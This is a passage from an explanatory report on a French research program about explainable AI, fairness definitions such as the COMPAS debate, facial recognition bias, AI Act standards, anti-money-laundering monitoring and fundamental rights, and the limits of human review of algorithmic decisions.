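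Some of the "wrong" judgments are debatable. A decision counted as an error if it disagreed with the researchers' prediction of missed payments, and a cautious lender might well refuse someone with debts in collection. Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results show that some explanations work better than others, but not whether any is better than none.

Together with Robex, these results suggest that an explanation helps most when the recipient can check it against independent facts. A borrower knows whether a debt collector has ever pursued her, for example, while a first-time saver may not know whether 40 percent in euro funds is too much.

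### What supervisors need from banks

Supervisors can check far more than a customer can. For *AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (2024), Bertrand, Eagan and colleagues held workshops with 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals on scenarios in which banks use AI against money laundering. Bertrand knew this setting well, since Télécom Paris describes her as a doctoral student both at the school and within the ACPR. The possible uses in her 2023 slides included sorting alerts, finding cases that existing systems had missed and dividing customers into groups. The workshops were meant to explore how a bank could justify such uses in an audit.

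The team compared what it heard with the legal requirements. It identified the AML duties that conflict with opaque models and listed seven needs supervisors have when a bank must justify a model. In an example from Télécom Paris, supervisors want to understand why a system missed certain signs of crime and whether the omission reveals a systemic flaw that merits a sanction. A workshop study of this size can identify what supervisors need, but not how many supervisors elsewhere would agree.

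The central conflict is that a bank must show that a scenario covers each risk it has mapped, but a learned model has no scenarios. Suppose a bank's risk map includes shell companies that receive money and quickly pass it on. With a rule-based system, the bank can show the supervisor a rule such as "raise an alert if 90 percent of a transfer leaves the account within two days", and run it on old transactions. A learned model may catch such a company because its behavior is unusual, but the bank can't point to the part of the model that covers shell companies. If many honest customers also move money quickly, the company's behavior may not be unusual enough for the model to catch.

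Explaining individual alerts would not solve this problem, because the supervisor also needs to know about the alerts the system failed to raise. The bank could test the model on past cases of each mapped risk and report how many it caught. The results would be useful evidence, but they would show little about how well the model detects methods that launderers have not used before. Maxwell told Carnot TSN that the ACPR would probably prefer banks to keep their old systems running alongside the new models, which would cost them more.

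The conflict does not always keep banks from using AI. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and supervisory authorities, covered two banks that used machine learning against money laundering. One authority decided case by case how much explanation was enough, and explainability had not prevented the use of more complex systems. How much opacity matters may therefore depend on both the supervisor and the model.

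Auditors also use explanations differently from customers. A customer may want reassurance about a single decision and often has only the explanation to rely on, but an auditor has to establish whether the bank is obeying the law and can compare the explanation with transaction records and other customers' outcomes. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the auditor may overlook a fault that affects thousands of accounts. For this reason, Bertrand and colleagues discuss explanations as evidence that must be reliable before a bank can base a justification on it. Post hoc explanations may not meet that standard, because they only approximate the model.

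Language models raise the same problem, since they can write plausible reasons for any alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) proposes two safeguards. Every important claim in the written reasons must refer to a stored piece of evidence, such as a transaction or a passage of bank policy, so that an auditor can check that the stated facts are true. The decision and the reasons must also change sensibly when someone changes a key fact, which helps to test whether that fact affected the decision. In the example of the teacher who deposits 10,000 euros, changing her job to restaurant owner should lower the suspicion and remove her job from the reasons.

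An explanation that doesn't help a customer may still help a supervisory authority. Bertrand noted that robo-advisers' explanations leave a written record, which can help authorities monitor the companies that sell insurance. But professionals may also trust explanations too much. Maxwell thinks the Robex results could apply to bank staff, who might become less vigilant if a model gives them too many explanations. This is plausible, but Robex did not test it, because its participants were choosing savings products, not reviewing alerts as part of their job.

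### Designing explanations with their users

Maxwell and Bruno Dumas of the University of Namur proposed a remedy in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, a 2023 report for the Brussels think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe). They reviewed EU law and found five purposes for explanations:

- Letting people contest a decision.
- Giving people information that the other side already has.
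- Controlling how well a system performs.
- Evaluating an algorithm's decisions.
- Making public administration transparent.

They also distinguished four kinds of recipient: data science teams, the people who operate the system, the people its decisions affect, and regulators, judges and auditors. Maxwell and Dumas argue that designers should tailor each explanation to its users and their tasks, since no explanation suits everyone and some have unintended consequences. In slides on the report, CERRE (2023) advises organizations to identify the trade-offs, discuss them with the people concerned, document them, and "only then" design the explanation.

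Bertrand similarly recommends giving up on a perfect explanation and designing ones that work fairly well for most people most of the time, according to Télécom Paris. In her thesis, she also favors interfaces that make users curious and skeptical, Carnot TSN reports.

However, consulting users is not enough. The Robex team asked users and regulators about their needs before it built anything, and its explanations still did not help. Another study from the program suggests this may be because users can prefer explanations they understand less well. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) interviewed 12 people about an AI system that recommended books and explained its choice with a graph linking readers to the books they had read. The participants generally found the graph easy to interpret but wanted more information about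 the books, so the researchers improved the graph and compared it with other designs in a larger study. Users said they preferred the graph, but they understood the text explanation better.

Designers therefore need to test whether an explanation improves people's decisions, as well as ask whether people like it. The test should include some wrong recommendations, as Robex did, because otherwise an explanation that makes people agree with every recommendation will look like a success.

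### Explaining as a moral duty

Joshua Brand, a co-author of the supervisors study, approaches explanations from moral philosophy. He argues that researchers usually take the need for explainability for granted, or cite a document that demands it, without saying why anyone ought to provide it. In a 2023 paper on public postal banks, he argued that using only explainable AI is essential to such a bank's identity as a public institution, a reason that does not depend on explanations improving decisions. As Télécom Paris presents his view, a bank may be morally required to use explainable systems even though they can be slower and less efficient than opaque ones.

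The program also argues more broadly that explaining a decision shows respect for the recipient's "humanity and vulnerability". This argument would apply to private companies too, whereas Brand's argument about postal banks depends on their public role. Maxwell makes a related point about human decision-makers, borrowing the term "process values" from the legal scholar Robert Summers for the worth of how people reach a decision, apart from whether the decision is right.

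The experiments can't refute this position, because they measured understanding, trust and choices, not what a bank owes its customers. A man whose bank refuses him a loan may deserve to know why even if he can do nothing about it. But the experiments matter to how a bank should fulfill the duty. If the reason for explaining is respect for the customer, a friendly explanation that makes him less likely to notice a bad recommendation doesn't show that respect, and a bank that knows this has a moral reason to change the explanation.

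## Fairness, human control and accountability

An explanation can show that a system treats two groups of people differently, but not whether the difference is unfair. That depends on the definition of fairness, and some common definitions cannot all be satisfied at once.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that an American defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it reoffended.

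Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. She related four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.
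- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of people who reoffend but whom the tool rates low risk.

The relation is:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

It follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN(1−FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk ratings by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

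Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, which satisfies Northpointe's definition of fairness, predictive parity. But people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in group A as in the other group, which violates ProPublica's definition, error rate balance. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent at the same positive predictive value, the tool would have to miss 80 percent of the people in that group who reoffend.

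When base rates differ, the conflict disappears only if the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With the PPV and FNR from the example, this difference alone would produce false positive rates of about 21 and 13 percent. The base rates may also be wrong. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group, its recorded rate will be too high relative to the other's.

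The formula can't show which definition to prefer. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the harm from a wrong rating depends on how the rating is used. A high-risk rating is a penalty if it leads to a longer sentence but may be a benefit if it leads to extra support.

The same arithmetic applies to a bank's money laundering alerts. When banks report that over 90 percent of alerts are false positives, they mean the PPV is below 0.1. The false positive rate, the share of honest customers who trigger an alert, can still be tiny because nearly all customers are honest. But if two groups have the same PPV and FNR, and money laundering is twice as common in one of them, honest customers in that group will be about twice as likely to trigger a false alert.

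### Fairness in facial recognition

Mélanie Gornet, one of the program's doctoral students, studied how engineers' choices affect fairness in facial authentication, which checks whether a person's face matches a recorded image. She began the work at France's national committee for digital ethics. In 2022 Gornet, Kirchner and Tessier, in *Operational fairness for facial authentication systems*, defined fairness as everyone having the same probability of being recognized in similar conditions. They built a neural network that learns to place photos of the same person close together, and tested seven design choices:

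- Sampling: choosing training photos at random gave fairer results than giving priority to certain underrepresented people.
- Normalization: putting the image data on a common scale seemed to worsen results for majority groups and did not affect minority groups.
- Augmentation: adding altered copies of the photos improved performance, including for minority groups, but widened the gaps between groups.
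- Network depth: this affected performance but had little effect on fairness.
- Margin: changing how far apart the network must place different people could improve fairness, at a small cost in performance.
- Learning rate: the setting that gave the best performance also gave the best fairness.
- Threshold: accepting less similar photos as a match let more people through but produced more false matches.

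The results count against the common view that unfairness comes only from unbalanced data. Augmentation also poses a moral problem. It makes the system work better for minority groups, but a developer who cares only about equal error rates would reject it, while one who cares most about the worst-served group would accept it.

These findings come from one system, so other networks may behave differently. The team counted a gap between two groups as significant only if their 90 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. This strict test can miss real gaps when a group is small.

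LIMPID, another Télécom Paris project on facial recognition, tries to correct unfairness during training. One method gives more weight to underrepresented people. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population but 5 percent of the photos, each of its photos would count four times. Another method requires the algorithm to have equal error rates across groups. The algorithm might then learn to pay special attention to small differences in eye shape within an underrepresented ethnic group, which could make it less accurate for another group.

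Once a system is in use, privacy rules can make its fairness hard to check. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of automatic border gates at European airports, which generally should not store personal data, including the reason a traveler's face failed to match the passport photo. Deleting the data protects travelers from misuse of their biometric records, but then a rejected traveler can't get an explanation, and the operator can't easily test whether the gates reject people with certain skin colors more often. The operator could test the gates on volunteers who agree to have their data kept, but the results might not match those for tired passengers in poor light.

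### What a technical standard can settle

The AI Act leaves many details, such as how large a gap between groups is allowed, to technical standards. Private standards organizations write these at the European Commission's request, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The manufacturer can then add the CE mark, as it would for a refrigerator. In CERRE's *Introducing Winston Maxwell* (2022), Maxwell said it remained to be seen how this process could address human rights.

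Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, conclude that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights. A standard can define measures of fairness and explain how to calculate them. It can also set out how to assess risks, or what a company's ethics officer should do. But it should not choose the right measure for a particular use or set an acceptable score, because a general threshold would amount to fixing how much discrimination the law accepts. A regulator or judge has to decide whether a remaining gap is illegal discrimination, since that depends on the facts of the case.

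Even the choice of a fairness measure can hide a judgment about rights. Suppose a facial recognition system has error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 9 percent in four groups. Its average is 3 percent, the same as if every group had a 3 percent error rate, so a measure based on averages would hide the disparity. Comparing the best and worst groups would reveal it, but that measure can change sharply after a small change in the test. If a standard lists both measures, a company can advertise whichever makes its product look better.

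Gornet and Maxwell also question whether standards organizations have the authority to make such choices. Industry dominates these organizations, and people affected by AI systems have no role in their work. Adding more public interest groups might not be enough, since the Ada Lovelace Institute considers this unlikely to give standards writers the legal guidance they need.

The case for standards is that companies can check their products against a written rule before selling them. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, suppliers that comply can declare for themselves that they meet the legal requirements. A judge, by contrast, usually rules only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case, which many people can't afford to do. Gornet and Maxwell accept that common tests help buyers compare products, encourage companies to compete on fairness, and give authorities a uniform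 way to check compliance.

A standard could perhaps set a minimum score that keeps the worst systems off the market, while leaving judges free to find discrimination in systems that pass. Gornet and Maxwell warn that companies might claim a system is "fair enough" once it meets a threshold and stop improving it. This is a real risk, but without a minimum, companies will set their own limits until a court or regulator intervenes.

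Only one of the AI Act's planned standards had been published by October 2026, so there is still little to test these arguments on. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately protect fundamental rights. The public has had a stronger claim to read the standards since March 2024, when the EU Court of Justice ordered the Commission to disclose four other standards that had been behind a paywall.

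### Money laundering checks and fundamental rights

Judges already use the proportionality test to assess limits on fundamental rights. In *Do AI-based anti-money laundering (AML) systems violate European fundamental rights?* (2021), Bertrand, Maxwell and Vamparys applied this test to the software that monitors bank customers' transactions. They found problems at every step, most of which also affect systems without AI. They had published an earlier version in 2020 and summarized it in Télécom Paris' *Current anti-money laundering (AML) techniques violate fundamental rights*.

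To be lawful, monitoring needs a legal basis precise enough for banks and customers to understand what it involves. AML laws are too vague, and regulators tend to expect more from banks as industry practice advances. Maxwell and his co-authors want regulations to specify which data banks must examine and how. A confidential government ruling could cover details that criminals might exploit, as already happens in cybersecurity law.

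Monitoring must also be suited to its aim, but nobody can tell how well it works. Banks don't find out whether their reports were useful, and the 2020 version estimated that the authorities investigate only 10 to 20 percent of them. The co-authors concluded that most reports serve no law enforcement purpose. That conclusion may go too far, since an old report could help a later investigation, but they add that the law does not allow collecting data just in case it is useful. They propose that the authorities give banks regular feedback, which could also help train AI systems to find the most serious crimes.

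Necessity requires the least intrusive measure that works. The EU Court of Justice ruled against general and indiscriminate processing in two cases about telecom data, yet banks analyze all their customers' transactions. The 2020 version proposed a light analysis of everyone to estimate risk, with intrusive profiling only for the riskiest customers and transactions. A court might still object because the light analysis covers everyone.

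The last step is to ask whether the intrusion is excessive. The 2021 article criticizes the use of the same monitoring for offenses ranging from terrorism to tax fraud, because the court allows intrusive monitoring only for the most serious crimes. Safeguards are also weak, since customers never learn that an alert has targeted them and no regulator oversees the whole process from the bank to the police. The article proposes that banks notify customers they have reported when doing so no longer endangers an investigation, and that data protection authorities or a separate commission oversee the entire system.

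AI makes these problems worse and adds another, explainability. A court in The Hague ruled that a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights because it was not transparent or explainable enough. In *Netherlands Welfare Case Sheds Light on Explainable AI for AML-CFT*, Maxwell and Vamparys applied the court's reasoning to AML systems.

The argument relies on comparing bank data with telecom and welfare data, and a court could decide that fighting money laundering justifies more intrusion. Still, Brewczyńska (2026) warns in *Combatting financial crime with AI* that the EU's revised AML rules, combined with the AI Act, may weaken the Act's human rights protections. According to EDRi's *Outsourcing crime control*, banks often close accounts or delay payments to avoid risk, and this often burdens people who are already marginalized.

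### What human control is for

A bank's analyst is supposed to notice when software flags a customer unfairly. In his 2022 habilitation thesis, Maxwell questioned how well such checks work. In *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques*, a talk that drew on the thesis, Maxwell (2023) asked how to ensure that the human adds value "and not the opposite". For human control to be effective, he argued, the reviewer must know how the algorithm works and where it fails, think about the decision in its context, and have the authority and practical means to change it.

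Reviewers often fall short of these conditions. Maxwell lists obstacles including boredom, time pressure, confusion about who does what, and lack of access to information beyond what the software used. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust, as they did in the Robex experiment. Good software can make the problem worse, because people tend to trust a system too much as it becomes more reliable. *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (Barot, 2024), by an analyst at the French data protection authority, also identifies users' misplaced trust as an obstacle to effective control.

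Adding a human reviewer does not automatically make a system safer, and can even increase the number of errors. Suppose software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If a reviewer corrects 20 of them but wrongly overturns 40 of the 950 correct decisions, the total rises to 70. To reduce the total while catching the same 20, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 20 correct decisions, or about 2 percent of them. The number of errors is not the only consideration, since a false accusation may be worse than a missed one.

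According to Télécom Paris, Maxwell thinks that human dignity and process values can require a human decision-maker. He said in his talk that human control serves to detect errors, provide a fair procedure and establish who is responsible. In a fair procedure, the person affected takes part in the decision and is judged by another human, who could one day be in the same position.

The two claims are consistent, because a reviewer can be bad at finding errors and still give someone a fair hearing. But the two purposes are harder to separate in practice. An analyst who accepts whatever the software recommends has not really considered the customer's case, so over-reliance undermines the fair procedure as well as the search for errors. And if a careful human makes more mistakes than the software, some people will get a wrong decision for the sake of a more dignified process. Maxwell recommends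 setting separate performance measures for each purpose and testing the human and the machine together against them. These tests would show the trade-off, but someone would still have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a fair hearing.

Using different checks for different purposes, as he also recommends, may be the best way to reduce the conflict. Engineers and auditors can look for patterns of error across thousands of decisions, which a person reviewing one file can't see. A human reviewer can then hear people who contest a decision. These hearings can also improve accuracy, because people may bring facts the software never had, such as a receipt for the car whose sale explains a cash deposit.

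This arrangement would not yet work for bank customers whose transactions trigger an AML alert, because they don't know about the alert and so can't contest it. An analyst's review may catch errors and make someone responsible for the decision, but the customer has no part in it. The proposal to inform customers after an investigation would therefore have to be implemented first.

### Independent review and the training of engineers

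Someone also has to check the choices that an AI system's operator makes. For risky systems, Beaudouin and colleagues proposed a procedure based on one used for offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong, including harm to society, and multiplies the severity of each harm by its probability. It then proposes measures to reduce each risk to an acceptable level. For example, the operator could keep logs to reduce the risk that a court would be unable to find the cause of an accident.

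An independent body, such as a safety or AI ethics regulator, would look for risks the operator had missed and could demand stronger measures. The agreed measures would be binding, and the regulator could audit and penalize the operator. Less risky systems would need only an internal committee, which would test them before launch and handle disputed cases afterward.

Like a standards writer, the regulator would have to decide what risk is acceptable, but it would do so for a particular system and use. This fits Gornet and Maxwell's view that violations of rights depend on context, though a court might still disagree with the regulator. The AI Act does not go as far because, as Gornet and Maxwell point out, the providers of many high-risk systems will assess their own compliance without an outside audit.

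The program also teaches second- and third-year engineering students and master's students in data science and AI to make and defend these choices. According to Télécom Paris' *Teaching engineers to understand ethical and regulatory constraints, and propose solutions*, students learn to discuss each trade-off with colleagues, document the decision and establish who is responsible for it, so that the organization can justify it later. They also apply the proportionality test in debates about real uses of AI.

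Students study how definitions of fairness conflict in lending, facial recognition and the prediction of reoffending. They discuss whether false positives or false negatives are worse in each case, and how fair an algorithm must be relative to a biased human. An engineer who had taken the course might record why she used augmentation in a facial recognition system even though it widened the gap between groups, what the error rates were with and without it, and who approved the choice. A judge could use this record as evidence when deciding whether the gap was lawful.
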